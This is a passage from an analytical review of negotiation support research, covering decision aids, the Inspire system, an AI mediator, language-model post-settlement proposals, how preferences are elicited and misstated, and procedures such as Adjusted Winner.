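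Without support, the students saw only a form for entering offers. With support, they also saw coloured bars showing how good an offer was for them and for the employer, and a graph of all the offers so far. The graph also marked the packages that the system estimated to be efficient, and students could click on one to use it as an offer. They could also press a button to get a suggested offer. The students had a sheet listing their own preferences and what the researchers described as an estimate of the employer's.

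The average score rose from 0.478 without support to 0.516 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Practice doesn't explain the gain, since students did better with support whether they had it first or second. But the averages conceal a good deal of variation. Adding up the three groups of students gives 45 who did better with support, 18 who did worse, 15 who did equally well and two who failed to agree both times. (The paper's own total for the first figure is 44, which leaves one student out.)

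Most of the improvement came from computer science students, whose scores rose from 0.438 to 0.515. Industrial engineering and business students each gained about 0.02, and neither gain was statistically significant. The business students had taken a course in negotiation, and they scored 0.544 without any support, higher than the computer science students scored with it. They came from a different university in a different country, so the course may not be the reason. Still, the comparison suggests that teaching people to negotiate is an alternative to negotiation software, one that the other experiments leave out.

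The system clearly changed what students offered. With it, they made almost six efficient offers per negotiation, compared with fewer than two and a half without it. The nine students who used neither the clickable graph nor the suggestion button scored 0.42 on average, against 0.53 for everyone else. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because students chose whether to click, and the nine may already have been the least interested or least able negotiators.

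The students' opinions also did not match their results. The industrial engineers agreed most strongly that the system improved their outcomes, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale. The computer scientists had gained far more but gave it 4.5. Students also thought the system made them negotiate faster, although in both experiments with engine parts, people with an aid negotiated for longer.

Aydoğan and Jonker measured the applicant's score, which limits what their experiment can show about joint gains. An applicant can score higher because the two sides found a trade, or because the employer got less. The rise in efficient offers suggests that trades plausibly explain at least part of the gain. But an adviser that works for one side serves that side equally well whether the gain comes from a trade or at the employer's expense.

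### What the messages contribute

Foroughi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the messages, because supported pairs had both the decision aid and the shared screen. Other experiments make it possible to separate the two effects fairly clearly.

Jones's original study varied only whether pairs received advice. All pairs bargained face to face, and after 12 minutes a computer suggested contracts to both sides in some pairs. In the integrative version, the pairs that received suggestions had higher joint scores. Goh and colleagues had everyone negotiate by text message, gave only some people the aid, and found a similar gain. So the aid improves agreements both when people talk and when they type.

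In 1997, Delaney, Foroughi and Perkins compared a decision aid alone with a decision aid plus an electronic channel. According to Goh and colleagues, pairs with computer support in integrative talks reached higher joint scores and more balanced contracts than pairs without it. Foroughi and co-authors later attributed the better contracts to the decision aid and the better attitudes to the communication tools, in a paper cited by Aydoğan and Jonker.

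The scores in the table also suggest that typing alone did not help people find trades. Unsupported pairs who spoke face to face in 1995 averaged 118.7 points in the integrative version, and pairs who could only exchange messages in 2000 averaged 117.8. This is only a rough comparison, because the two experiments differed in other ways, including how they paid people.

Typing may have drawbacks that cancel its benefits. In *Schmooze or Lose*, Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2000) found that people negotiating by e-mail made more complex offers covering several issues at once, which should make trades easier to see. But they also engaged in less of the small talk that builds rapport and asked fewer clarifying questions. Foroughi and colleagues describe an experiment by Sheffield that compared typed conferences, a room where people had screens and could see each other, telephone calls and meetings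 in person. Joint scores were higher when people could hear each other, and also when the experimenter had told them to cooperate.

The software can also prevent impasses, but these studies could hardly have detected that benefit. In the 1995 experiment, for example, every pair reached an agreement. Wolfe and Murthy (2005), in *Negotiation Support Systems in Budget Negotiations*, studied a supervisor and a subordinate who had to agree on a performance budget. The budget was the only issue, so they had nothing to trade. But when the supervisor expected more than the subordinate could deliver, pairs who met face to face reached an impasse significantly more often than pairs who used a negotiation support system. This was true regardless of how much the two had to concede to reach an agreement.

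In distributive bargaining, software can't enlarge the fixed amount, but it may help people agree on how to divide it, and an agreement that both prefer to their fallback leaves both better off. The effect on relationships was less favourable. People who had met face to face perceived less personal conflict afterwards, which made them more satisfied, and this in turn improved the subordinates' later performance. Subordinates who had used the system perceived more conflict about the task itself, which also improved their performance.

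The students who used both tools in 1995 preferred the decision aid. They rated it 6.91 out of 7 overall in the integrative version and 6.25 in the distributive version, while they rated the messaging tool about 5 in both. The difference is unsurprising, since they sat across a table from each other and had little need to type. People in different cities might well have rated the tools differently.

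### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

The experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* compared an AI mediator with a novice human mediator and with no mediator. In the scenario, a buyer claims an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they can settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies.

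The 164 human participants all played the seller. They divided 100 points among the issues according to their own priorities and could earn a bonus for getting what they said they wanted. This makes the task more realistic than one with a fixed point sheet, though sellers' stated priorities before and after the dispute matched only moderately. The human mediators were 50 crowd workers who, like the AI, could see both sides' points. The AI mediator used a small language model to decide when to step in and a larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5, to write the messages.

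The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay for the shipping, and that both sides update their reviews. A human mediator, by contrast, told the parties that they would both have to compromise.

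The evidence that these suggestions improved the agreements is much weaker. In disputes that offered more room for trades, joint scores were higher with the AI mediator than with the human one (p = 0.056). If the type of mediator made no difference to how well people used that room, chance would still produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in eighteen. The same pattern was significant for the sellers' own scores (p = 0.04) but not for the buyers' (p = 0.16). Testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

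The comparison of joint scores also left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none. Because it counted every failed negotiation as zero points for both sides, a higher joint score could mean better terms or simply more settlements.

Disputes with the AI mediator were settled somewhat more often, but the difference could easily be chance. The parties walked away in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one (p = 0.53). Surprisingly, the human mediators did no better than having no mediator, but they were untrained, and a professional might have done much better.

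The AI mediator also seems to have calmed people. The sellers' messages expressed less negative emotion after it spoke than before, while the human mediators had no significant effect on this. (A language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched those of human readers moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.) Either the AI mediator's proposals or its calming effect could improve agreements, so it is again hard to separate the advice from the messages. To find out which matters, experimenters would have to test some mediators that calm people without proposing terms and others that only propose terms.

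The biggest limitation is that the buyer was always an AI, running on the older model GPT-4o, with the same priorities every time. The researchers used an AI buyer because they wanted disputes that needed a mediator, and many human buyers don't get angry. But this means the joint gains include gains to a program with assigned preferences. These data can't show whether an angry human buyer would have accepted the same proposals.

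### From students to real contracts

Nearly all of these results come from students or paid volunteers with no stake in the outcome beyond a small bonus. Foroughi and colleagues defend this by citing a 1964 study that found industrial sales staff and college students bargained in strongly similar ways. That is reassuring, but the unrealistic features of the task seem a bigger worry than the choice of participants.

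A point sheet gives the software information it rarely has in practice. A real purchasing manager first has to work out how many days of delay are worth a longer warranty, and the program's ranking of contracts can be only as accurate as that estimate. The 1995 experiment also assumed that both sides were willing to indicate their priorities, though Foroughi and colleagues admit that they aren't always. The point sheet and this assumption probably make the software look better than it would in real negotiations.

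Other features work in the opposite direction. A problem with four issues and about 750 possible contracts is small, and people should miss more trades when a contract has thirty clauses. Professionals may be better at finding trades than students, but they also negotiate harder contracts. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The few studies of people with real conflicts had more mixed results. Foroughi and colleagues summarise one from 1973, in which labour and management at a chemical firm re-enacted the last week of a dispute. A program showed both sides graphs of how much weight each person gave to each issue. Their judgements of 25 possible contracts moved closer together, and they understood each other's views better. In another study, pairs worked on real problems between them, some with an interactive decision aid and others after watching a video about resolving conflicts. Almost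 all the pairs with the aid reached a consensus, compared with half of the others, but the pairs who had watched the video produced better solutions.

Case studies of actual negotiations are mostly favourable, but Foroughi and colleagues complain that their writers often did not examine the systems critically. In two labour negotiations at the University of Arizona, participants praised the software for making the wording clearer, reducing mistrust and cutting the time spent typing up notes. The software also helped them explore and rank the issues. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the contracts were better than those the parties would have reached in an ordinary meeting.

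The evidence for the missed-trades view is good but limited. People overlook trades, and a program that knows roughly what both sides want can help them find most of the ones they miss. It is still unclear how much of this gain remains when the program has to learn what people want from the people themselves.

An experiment could answer this question by recruiting people with a real contract to negotiate and randomly assigning them to ordinary talks, a decision aid, an electronic channel, or both tools. Another group could take a short negotiation course instead. The researchers would need to report failed talks separately from the quality of the agreements, and to ask both parties some months later whether they would rather have had the terms the program ranked highest. The experiment would also have to be much larger than earlier ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in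 failed talks from 54 per cent with no mediator to 47 per cent with the AI mediator, researchers would need about 800 disputes in each group, whereas the jersey experiment had between 50 and 59.

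## When shown a better agreement, do people take it?

In the engine-parts experiments, the decision aids displayed good contracts while people were still bargaining. A negotiator who ignored one might have been saving it for later or expecting the other side to say no, so ignoring it was not necessarily a refusal. Responses to a proposal made after the first deal are easier to interpret, because both sides know what they have and can keep it if they don't like the alternative.

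Few studies have tested such proposals, and their results vary widely. With older systems, between about an eighth and a fifth of those who could have improved their deal did so. In the most recent study, 87 per cent of pairs accepted a new deal that a language model wrote for them.

### Systems that reopened the talks

Negotiation Assistant, the system presented in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, checked each deal against both sides' stated preferences and suggested Pareto improvements. According to Yang and Nyarko, fourteen pairs with an inefficient deal reached this stage, six of them reopened the talks, and three ended with better terms. With so few pairs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 50 per cent.

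The participants' explanations are more informative than the rate. They said their preferences had shifted during the negotiation, so the suggested packages no longer appealed to them. They also said that reopening the deal brought back the uncomfortable part of bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Teich and colleagues saw similar reluctance among students who used two other systems. Kersten and Noronha (1997) report in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report* that these students often reached inefficient deals and did not want to switch to an efficient one when they saw it.

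Inspire has data on many more people. Kersten and Mallory reported that, up to March 1998, only 18 per cent of users with an inefficient deal wanted to continue. Cray and Kersten extended the count to September 1998, so the two samples largely overlap. They had usable records for 528 people who reached a deal, which was already efficient for 210 of them. Of the other 318, only 66 (20.8 per cent) entered the post-settlement phase, and 39.4 per cent of those did not choose an efficient agreement. The remaining 40 people were one in eight of those who could have done better. The number who gained may be slightly higher, since someone can improve a deal without making it fully efficient.

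It isn't entirely clear what the other 252 people turned down. Kersten and Noronha write that Inspire first asked users whether they wanted it to search, and showed them packages only after both said yes. But Kersten and Mallory write that it displayed up to five efficient packages and invited users to continue, and Cray and Kersten reproduce an invitation page that lists such packages. If the question came first, most users declined a search without knowing what it would find. The refusals are strong evidence for the reasonable-refusal view only if users saw the packages first, because they would then have declined specific terms that, by their own ratings, were at least as good as the deal they had.

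Individual users may also have been less reluctant than the figure of 20.8 per cent suggests. Cray and Kersten write that the rest did not want to continue, but Inspire continued only if both sides agreed, so some of the rest may have been willing users with unwilling partners. If everyone decided independently, about 46 per cent of users would have had to agree for 21 per cent of pairs to continue.

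### Who went back

Cray and Kersten compared negotiators who entered the post-settlement phase with those who did not. Those who entered had sent more offers (p = 0.002), and more of their offers came with a message (p = 0.001). The two groups did not differ significantly on the other features tested: the total number of messages, their average length, the time between exchanges, the time left before the deadline, and how friendly the opponent seemed. Their ratings of friendliness were almost identical (p = 0.94).

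Cray and Kersten suggest that exchanging offers, and giving reasons for them, builds momentum that carries people into another round. They also mention an opposite explanation, that a long series of offers may mean the talks were difficult and the deal disappointing, which would give people more reason to improve it.

Either way, the result counts against part of the reasonable-refusal view, which implies that people who worked hard for a deal will be less willing to reopen it. If the number of offers measures effort, those who worked hardest were the most willing. The deadline result also suggests that users were not simply running out of time, although someone with two weeks left may still prefer to spend that time on something else.

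Cray and Kersten do not say whether they stopped counting offers at the first deal. Users could send more offers in the post-settlement phase, so if the count includes those, people who entered the phase would have higher totals for that reason alone. The friendliness result is also weaker than it looks, because only 169 people answered the question, and they answered it after the whole negotiation was over.

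In *Why can't we settle again?* (2016), Gettinger, Filzmoser and Köszegi returned to the same system and bicycle-parts case. Yang and Nyarko report that 163 pairs reached an inefficient deal, 52 of them entered the post-settlement phase, and 21, again about one in eight of the 163, improved their terms. Although the 52 pairs had agreed to look for a better deal, about half of them exchanged no more than one message. The chance of an improvement varied with the pair's gender mix and the difference in their language skills.

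### A language model that writes the new deal

Yang and Nyarko ran their experiment in January 2026 with adults in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The task came from a Harvard Law School teaching case in which a geography teacher has bought a web domain by mistake and the owner of a small business wants it. The two negotiators typed messages to each other and could make binding offers of a price and, if they wished, other terms. Of the 344 people who negotiated, 319 reached a deal.

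In the control group, that deal was final. In the treatment group, each person then had a private three-minute interview with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The model had access to the deal and the messages but not to the person's confidential instructions, though people could paste in any part of those. The interview began with a prompt for the person to describe their situation, and the model then suggested terms that might interest them. A second copy of the model then wrote a replacement deal. Each person saw the old and new deals side by side and privately accepted or refused the new one.

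Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, one side accepted in nine, and neither accepted in one. In total, 139 of the 150 people (93 per cent) accepted. Men and women accepted at almost the same rate.

The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and fell in the other two. Every proposal added terms other than price. Only 12 of the 75 deals that the same pairs had negotiated themselves contained such terms, and most of the terms in those 12 merely restated the price or who would own the domain. In 70 proposals, the model specified when and how the buyer would pay, and in 65 it specified how the transfer would work and who would cover the fees. Fewer proposals contained side promises, guarantees about the domain or a requirement for written documents.

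People in the treatment group were also happier. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
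| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last is not. Satisfaction rose by a little under half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect for a three-minute conversation and a page of text. Surprisingly, clarity did not improve, even though the model mostly spelled out payment and transfer. People already rated their own less detailed deals above 6 for clarity, so either the scale left little room for improvement or they did not feel anything was missing.

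### Where the older systems lost people

An overall success rate combines how many people went back to look for a better deal with how many of those people ended up with one. The table shows the two separately.

| System and year of publication | Could have improved | Went back | Ended with new terms | Success among those who went back | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation Assistant, 1997 | 14 pairs | 6 (43%) | 3 | 50% | 21% |
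| Inspire, 1999 | 318 people | 66 (21%) | 40 | 61% | 13% |
| Inspire, 2016 | 163 pairs | 52 (32%) | 21 | 40% | 13% |
| Language model, 2026 | 75 pairs | 75 (all) | 65 | 87% | 87% |

(The last row assumes that all 75 deals had room for improvement. Nobody could check this, because the experiment had no scores.)

Most of the gap comes from whether people decide to go back. If 87 per cent of the Inspire users of 1999 who went back had succeeded, overall success would have risen only from 13 to 18 per cent. At the same rate, success among the pairs in the 2016 study would have risen from 13 to 28 per cent.

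People in the web-domain experiment did not choose whether to seek a proposal. The interview was part of a paid task they had signed up for, and the instructions told them about it before they started negotiating. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a proposal once they have it, but provides very little evidence about whether they would have asked for one. Its 87 per cent is more fairly compared with the 40 to 61 per cent success rate among people who went back for a second round in the older systems. Even this comparison favours the older systems, because those people had volunteered and were presumably the keenest.

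There are two gaps to explain. The larger is between systems that let people decline to look at new terms and an experiment where they had to look. The smaller is between two groups who did look, one that often failed to agree on any new terms and one that nearly always said yes.

### Fresh preferences

The complaints of Negotiation Assistant's users support Yang and Nyarko's view that the older systems relied on out-of-date preferences.

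The case is weaker for Inspire because users could revise their ratings at any time until the first deal, and Kersten and Noronha noticed that some did so often. But these users seemed to want a graph that showed them finishing with a high score, so their latest ratings were not necessarily their most accurate.

Stale preferences can explain why someone looks at five packages and dislikes them all, but can't easily explain why someone declines to look, unless that person already suspects the ratings are wrong. So this explanation fits the smaller gap much better than the larger one.

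The interviews seem to have filtered out terms that people didn't want. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews that Yang and Nyarko analysed, more than any other subject, presumably because the model kept suggesting it. Only 29 of the 105 people who took a position on it clearly wanted it. Without the interviews, a system that predicted what a teacher and a shop owner might like would have put unwanted promises into many contracts.

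### One decision instead of another negotiation

Inspire's users had to bargain again over which package to take. In the earlier example, showing the buyer and the seller packages A, B and C would give them something new to argue about, because each has a different favourite. If they saw only B, each would just have to decide whether it was better than what they have, and both could accept it.

This is probably an important part of the explanation. It fits what Negotiation Assistant's users said about the discomfort of reopening a deal, and the silence of so many pairs in the study by Gettinger and colleagues. It may also explain why the mix of people in a pair mattered on Inspire, where they had to persuade each other to make a change. Nobody had to do that in the web-domain experiment, but Yang and Nyarko compared the acceptance rates of individual men and women, not of mixed and same-sex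 pairs, so their result doesn't settle the question.

People may also have declined to go back at all because they didn't want to bargain more, which could help explain the larger gap. The finding about offers is some evidence against this. If people had mainly been tired of bargaining, those who had made the most offers should have been the least willing to continue.

The drawback of a single proposal is that whoever writes it also decides how to divide the gain. This caused little visible trouble in the web-domain experiment because the model almost never changed the price. A proposal that changed the price by $500 in exchange for a faster transfer would be a harder test.

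### Adding terms instead of changing them

An Inspire deal settles all four issues, so any improvement has to change something the two sides have already agreed. Usually at least one of them has to give something up. For example, Cypress, the buyer, might get its bicycle parts sooner but pay more for them. The new deal may be better overall by Cypress's own ratings, but the buyer can see the higher price on the screen and may regret it.

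Nearly all the web-domain deals specified only a price, so the model could keep that price and add the missing terms. Yang and Nyarko say a post-settlement proposal has to overcome status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one has. The proposals in their experiment had much less of it to overcome than usual, because accepting one meant keeping the original bargain and adding to it.

Some of the added terms burdened one side. For example, a seller who has to pay the transfer fee is worse off by that amount unless they get something in return. Some of the proposals may therefore have contained real trades, where one side gave something up to get something else, but the published results count the kinds of terms in the proposals and don't show how often this happened.

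This limits how far the 87 per cent applies to other negotiations. Two companies signing a supply contract normally start from a template that already covers payment dates, delivery and documents. An AI system meant to improve such a contract has fewer gaps to fill and must more often persuade people to change terms they have already agreed. The experience with Inspire is closer to that situation, although its users were mostly students negotiating a made-up case involving a bicycle company.

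### Briefing, bonus and attention

Some features of the web-domain experiment could have raised acceptance regardless of what the proposals contained. Before negotiating, people in the treatment group read that the researchers had built an AI system to find "win-win improvements to agreements". People who believed this would tend to see the new deal as an improvement before reading it, and even those who didn't may have guessed what the researchers hoped for.

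The bonus pushed in the same direction. Participants earned $3 for taking part and up to $3 more depending on how good their final agreement was, judged on "the full agreement, including price and other terms". The instructions gave no formula, so a participant who saw a bare price next to a price with six sensible clauses could reasonably guess that the longer agreement would earn more. Inspire users, by contrast, could see exactly how each package scored on their own ratings, and many still weren't interested.

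The stakes were also imaginary, since a seller who accepted a clause promising a month of technical help would never have to provide it. In a real sale, the seller would probably read that clause more carefully.

The control group had no interview, no briefing about win-win improvements and no second deal to consider. These differences could explain much of the gap in satisfaction, though not the acceptance rate, since the control group had nothing to accept. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that someone who has spent three minutes describing their needs to an attentive interviewer may feel better about any outcome. Kersten and Mallory made a related point in 1998, in response to a proposal by Korhonen and colleagues to bring in an expert to overcome refusals. They argued that a third party changes the context and dynamics of a negotiation, so its outcome can't be compared with one reached without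 help.

The data show no sign that people put less effort into their first deal when they expected an AI system to improve it. Less effort would have made the first deal easier to improve. Sixteen per cent of the treatment group's first deals included terms other than price, compared with about 10 per cent of the control group's. Less effort should have made the treatment group's share smaller, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

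### What a yes can show

Yang and Nyarko conclude from the acceptance rate that their system could routinely find Pareto improvements. This goes further than the evidence allows.

Suppose the teacher sells the domain for $2,500, and the model proposes that the teacher transfer it within seven days and answer technical questions for a month. If the buyer has a product launch next week and the teacher has plenty of time, the buyer gains a lot, the teacher loses almost nothing, and the new deal is a real Pareto improvement. If the teacher was going to transfer the domain the next morning anyway and the buyer has no technical questions, nobody gains anything, but both accept because the clauses look professional and do no harm. If the buyer turns out to have many questions and the teacher spends two weekends answering them, the teacher is worse off and accepted by mistake.

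The experiment would record the same two acceptances each time. An acceptance shows at most that, when they clicked the button, the person expected the new deal to be no worse for them, which is less than a Pareto improvement requires.

Even worthless proposals could have been accepted about as often. If 93 per cent of people will approve a harmless and sensible-looking contract, and the two sides decide independently, both will approve it about 86 per cent of the time, close to the observed 87 per cent. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the proposals were valuable or merely harmless, though the higher satisfaction is some evidence that they had value.

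Refusals are just as ambiguous, because an Inspire user who keeps an inefficient deal may have spotted a flaw in the suggested package or may have missed an easy gain. *Conducting Dyadic Multiple Issue Negotiation Experiments* warns that when the researcher assigns the points, people who refuse may also be following their own values.

My reading of the record therefore has to be a modest one.

People readily approve a single, finished proposal that leaves their bargain intact, but they rarely volunteer to reopen a bargain. The evidence doesn't yet show how much of this difference comes from better proposals and how much from asking people an easier question.

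### An experiment that would separate the causes

The web-domain experiment differed from the Inspire studies in several ways at once. A crossed experiment, in which researchers vary each feature independently of the others, could show which of them matter. It would need three variations:

- **Timing:** the model interviews half of the pairs before they negotiate and half after they have a deal.
- **Procedure:** half of the pairs receive one proposal to accept or refuse, and half receive several packages and have to agree on one.
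- **Room for additions:** half of the pairs negotiate only a price at first, and half have to settle every issue, so that any improvement must change something they have agreed.

Combining these three features gives eight groups. Each pair would count towards all three comparisons, so the study would need fewer pairs than three separate experiments. If any one feature raised acceptance from 60 to 75 per cent, about 300 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting whether the features reinforce each other would take many more pairs.

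All the groups should read the same neutral briefing, which would say that the new terms may or may not suit them. One further group would be interviewed but receive no proposal, to show how much of the extra satisfaction comes from the attention. Another would receive generic clauses that the model wrote without reading the interviews. If people accepted these nearly as often as the tailored clauses, a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the model can find trades.

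The terms should also have consequences. Yang and Nyarko suggest payoffs that researchers can score, so they can check whether a new deal is a Pareto improvement. But if a point sheet fixes what people want, they have no reason to change their preferences during the talks, and the experiment can't test whether interviewing them again helps. People could instead negotiate over something real. Korhonen and colleagues proposed trading course credit for Swiss chocolates or dollars, though Kersten and Mallory thought some students might be uncomfortable buying credit. A small freelance job would avoid that problem. Two people could negotiate the fee, deadline and number of revisions for a logo, which one would then design for the other.

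A few days after the deal, and again after the job, the researchers could ask each person privately how much money they would want to go back to the original terms. A person who would go back for nothing gained little from the new deal, even if they accepted it at once, and one who would pay to go back made a mistake by accepting.

Finally, some pairs should be free to skip the interview and keep the deal they have. Most people on Inspire left at that point.

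## Does the proposal reflect what the parties want?

When someone refuses a package with a higher score, the score may be wrong. In the earlier example, the buyer gave price 30 points, delivery 60 and payment 10, and Nash's rule selected package A, which scores 60 for the buyer. Suppose the buyer's true weights are 60 for price, 30 for delivery and 10 for payment. Package A gives the seller its preferred price, so it is worth only 30 points to the buyer, compared with 50 for the deal they already have. The buyer is right to refuse, although the software would record the refusal as turning down a gain.

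The wrong weights also hide a good trade. With the true weights, package C gives each side 60 points and is the only one of the 27 packages that both sides would prefer to the midpoints.

So past refusals are informative only if errors like this are rare.

### Four ways to find out what people want

The simplest method is direct rating, in which people divide 100 points among the issues and then give points to each option. It is quick and people find it easy. In a survey Kersten and Noronha published in 1998, Inspire users rated the difficulty of weighting the issues at 2.8 on a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 7, and of rating the options at 3.1. Inspire's whole procedure, including rating complete packages, took them about 15 minutes.

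The weight a party gives an issue should depend on how much the available options differ. The typical error is to weight an issue by how important it sounds. A buyer in a hurry may give delivery 60 points without noticing that the earliest and latest dates on offer are three days apart, while the prices differ by $20,000.

Rating whole packages, as in conjoint analysis, should catch some of these errors because the user has to compare actual dates with actual prices. But a package with many issues is hard to judge. If a user looks only at the price and the date, the regression will give the other issues little or no weight, even if the user cares about them.

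A third method is to ask about the interests behind the issues. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator*, write that people typically don't know their preferences and have to work them out by engaging with the topic. Users of their system first set sliders to show how much each interest matters to them. For a job applicant, one interest might be family life. They then tick the issues that affect each interest, such as salary or working from home, and use more sliders to show how strongly. The program combines the answers:

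weight of an issue = the sum, over all interests, of (importance of the interest × the issue's share in that interest)

Suppose our buyer has two interests, meeting a launch date (weighted 60 per cent) and saving cash (40 per cent). The launch depends entirely on delivery. Cash depends three-quarters on price and one-quarter on payment terms. Delivery then gets 60 points, price gets three-quarters of the 40 points for cash, or 30, and payment terms get the remaining 10.

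This takes more steps than direct rating, and a mistake at any step carries through to the weights. For example, a buyer who forgets that late payment would free up money for the launch will give payment too few points. The system also relies on a designer's prewritten model of how well each option serves each interest. Users can't correct this model because they don't see it.

A conversational interview, like the three-minute one in Yang and Nyarko's experiment, requires the least effort from the user. People don't have to give numbers, and they can mention things that no designer listed. But the interviewer learns only what comes up. That may be why an AI agent in Project Deal, an experiment in which agents traded for people, bought someone a duplicate of their own snowboard. A model also has to guess how much money a preference like "fairly soon would be good" is worth to the user.

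### Scores with a known right answer

Researchers normally can't check people's stated preferences, because only the people themselves know what they want. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018), in *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems*, avoided this problem by studying people who negotiated for someone else. Between 2015 and 2017, Inspire users played agents for a musician, Fado, or an entertainment company, Mosico. They negotiated over concerts, songs, royalties and a signing bonus, with 240 possible packages.

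Each agent read a description of what the client wanted, with bar charts showing how much every issue and option mattered. The researchers measured the bars to get the correct scores, and compared these with the scores the agents entered by direct rating.

To put everything in the right order, agents had to do little more than give a longer bar more points than a shorter one. Yet only 23 per cent of Fado's agents and 31 per cent of Mosico's managed it. Both agents had the order right in just 32 of the 353 pairs that reached a deal.

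For those 32 pairs, Wachowicz and Roszkowska calculated which package Nash's rule would select from the agents' scores. It matched the package the rule would select from the clients' true preferences in only nine cases. They count six of the 32 proposals as inefficient by the clients' true scores. Their published scores imply at least nine, because they leave out a package, proposed three times, that is worse for each side by two or three points than another available package.

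The harm to the clients was smaller than one would expect from these figures, because most of the wrong proposals were close to the correct package. The correct package was worth 76 points to Mosico and 84 to Fado, while the proposed packages averaged about 77 and 79.

But these were the most accurate tenth of the pairs, and the paper did not calculate proposals for the rest. The calculation also assumed that both clients would get zero points without an agreement. A program that tries to improve an existing deal has much less room for error. Losing five points hardly matters to a client who would otherwise get nothing, but it can turn a three-point improvement into a loss.

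Reading a chart of someone else's wishes is also a different task from stating your own. These agents could misunderstand the client, which a person negotiating for themselves can't do. But the client's preferences were fixed and clearly displayed, whereas people often have to discover their own. So the agents' error rate may not apply to people who negotiate for themselves, whose own rate could be higher or lower. The agents' rate is more directly relevant to lawyers, purchasing managers and AI agents, who all act for others.

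Wachowicz and Roszkowska suspect that many agents had trouble with numbers, so they also tried a method that requires none from the user. The user ranks a set of packages, each with the best option on every issue except one, so comparing two of them involves a trade-off between only two issues. A program then works out scores that fit the ranking. The researchers simulated the rankings from the agents' own ratings, and the resulting proposals were right in five of the 32 cases. On average, these proposals were about as good for the clients as those from direct rating.

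Later experiments tested the ranking method on people. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2022), in *Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?*, found that ranking did worse than direct rating unless the researchers chose the packages to be ranked. An enhanced version added some elements of direct rating and let users refine their scores in several rounds. It produced better scores but probably required more work, and users had mixed opinions of it.

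### Catching errors during the talks

The 2018 paper recommends that software check the reliability of people's ratings before the talks and ask again if the ratings seem unreliable. People may also notice a mistake only once they are bargaining. For such cases, Xuan (2023) designed an addition to the Pocket Negotiator in a master's thesis at Delft, *Mechanism to Detect Mismatches and Provide Recommendations about the Users’ Preference*. When the weights seem wrong, it pauses the negotiation and recommends new ones, taking into account how confident users say they are.

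Xuan tested the idea in six simulations, which combined three levels of confidence with large and small errors in the weights. The system made better suggestions after the weights were updated. This shows that the mechanism can work, but because the users were simulated, the tests can't show whether real people would recognise their mistake or accept whatever weights the program recommended.

Any program that infers weights from someone's offers can also be misled, because people make offers for tactical reasons. The union negotiator in Kersten and Noronha's story made an inefficient offer to leave room for later concessions. A program could easily infer from that offer that the union cared less about salary than it had said.

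### Preferences that change

Ratings that are accurate when people enter them can also be out of date by the time there is a deal. Users of Negotiation Assistant gave this as a reason for rejecting its suggestions. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* gives a rough measure of how much priorities shift. In its jersey dispute, the average rank correlation between sellers' stated priorities before and after was 0.58, where 1 means the same order both times and 0 means no relation.

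With four issues, the correlation is 0.6 if the top two issues trade places and so do the bottom two. A program that relied on the first ranking would then treat the seller's second priority as the most important. But 0.6 is an average, so most sellers may have barely changed their order while a few reversed it.

The figure also doesn't show how much people changed their minds. Some would have given different answers a few minutes later even without a dispute, because dividing 100 points is partly guesswork. Others may have lost the argument over the refund and decided they had never cared much about it. To separate these effects, researchers would need a comparison group that stated its preferences twice, with an unrelated task in between.

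The bonus for achieving stated priorities is another complication, because it gave sellers reason to stick to those priorities but also to put their points on whatever they expected to win easily.

### Deliberately wrong numbers

People can also misstate their weights on purpose, as in the earlier example where a false report made Nash's rule select C instead of A. A smaller lie works too. If the buyer's true weights are 30, 60 and 10 but the buyer reports 30, 50 and 20, package A appears to be worth only 50 points, no better than the existing deal, so Nash's rule selects B. The buyer's true score rises from 60 to 65, the seller's falls from 90 to 75, and the total falls from 150 to 140.

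Software would struggle to tell a lie this small from an honest mistake. The lie changes the buyer's points for the various options by 30 in total. In the 2018 study, even the agents who ranked everything in the right order were off by 33 to 38 points on average, and agents overall were off by about 70, though their case had more options, so errors could add up more.

If both sides lie, the trade can disappear. Suppose the buyer reports weights of 60, 30 and 10, and the seller reports 85, 10 and 5 when its true weights are 60, 10 and 30. Both now seem to care mainly about price. Under the reported weights, no package is better than the midpoints for both sides, so the program proposes nothing and each side stays at 50 points, even though four packages would have made both better off.

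### Adjusted Winner

Some procedures make the division harder to exploit, though they don't remove the temptation. The best known is Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised. Each party divides 100 points among the issues, and each issue first goes to the party that gave it more points. If one party is then ahead, it gives up issues, or parts of them, until the two totals are equal. It starts with the issue where the ratio of its points to the other party's is closest to one, because there it loses the fewest points for each point the other party gains.

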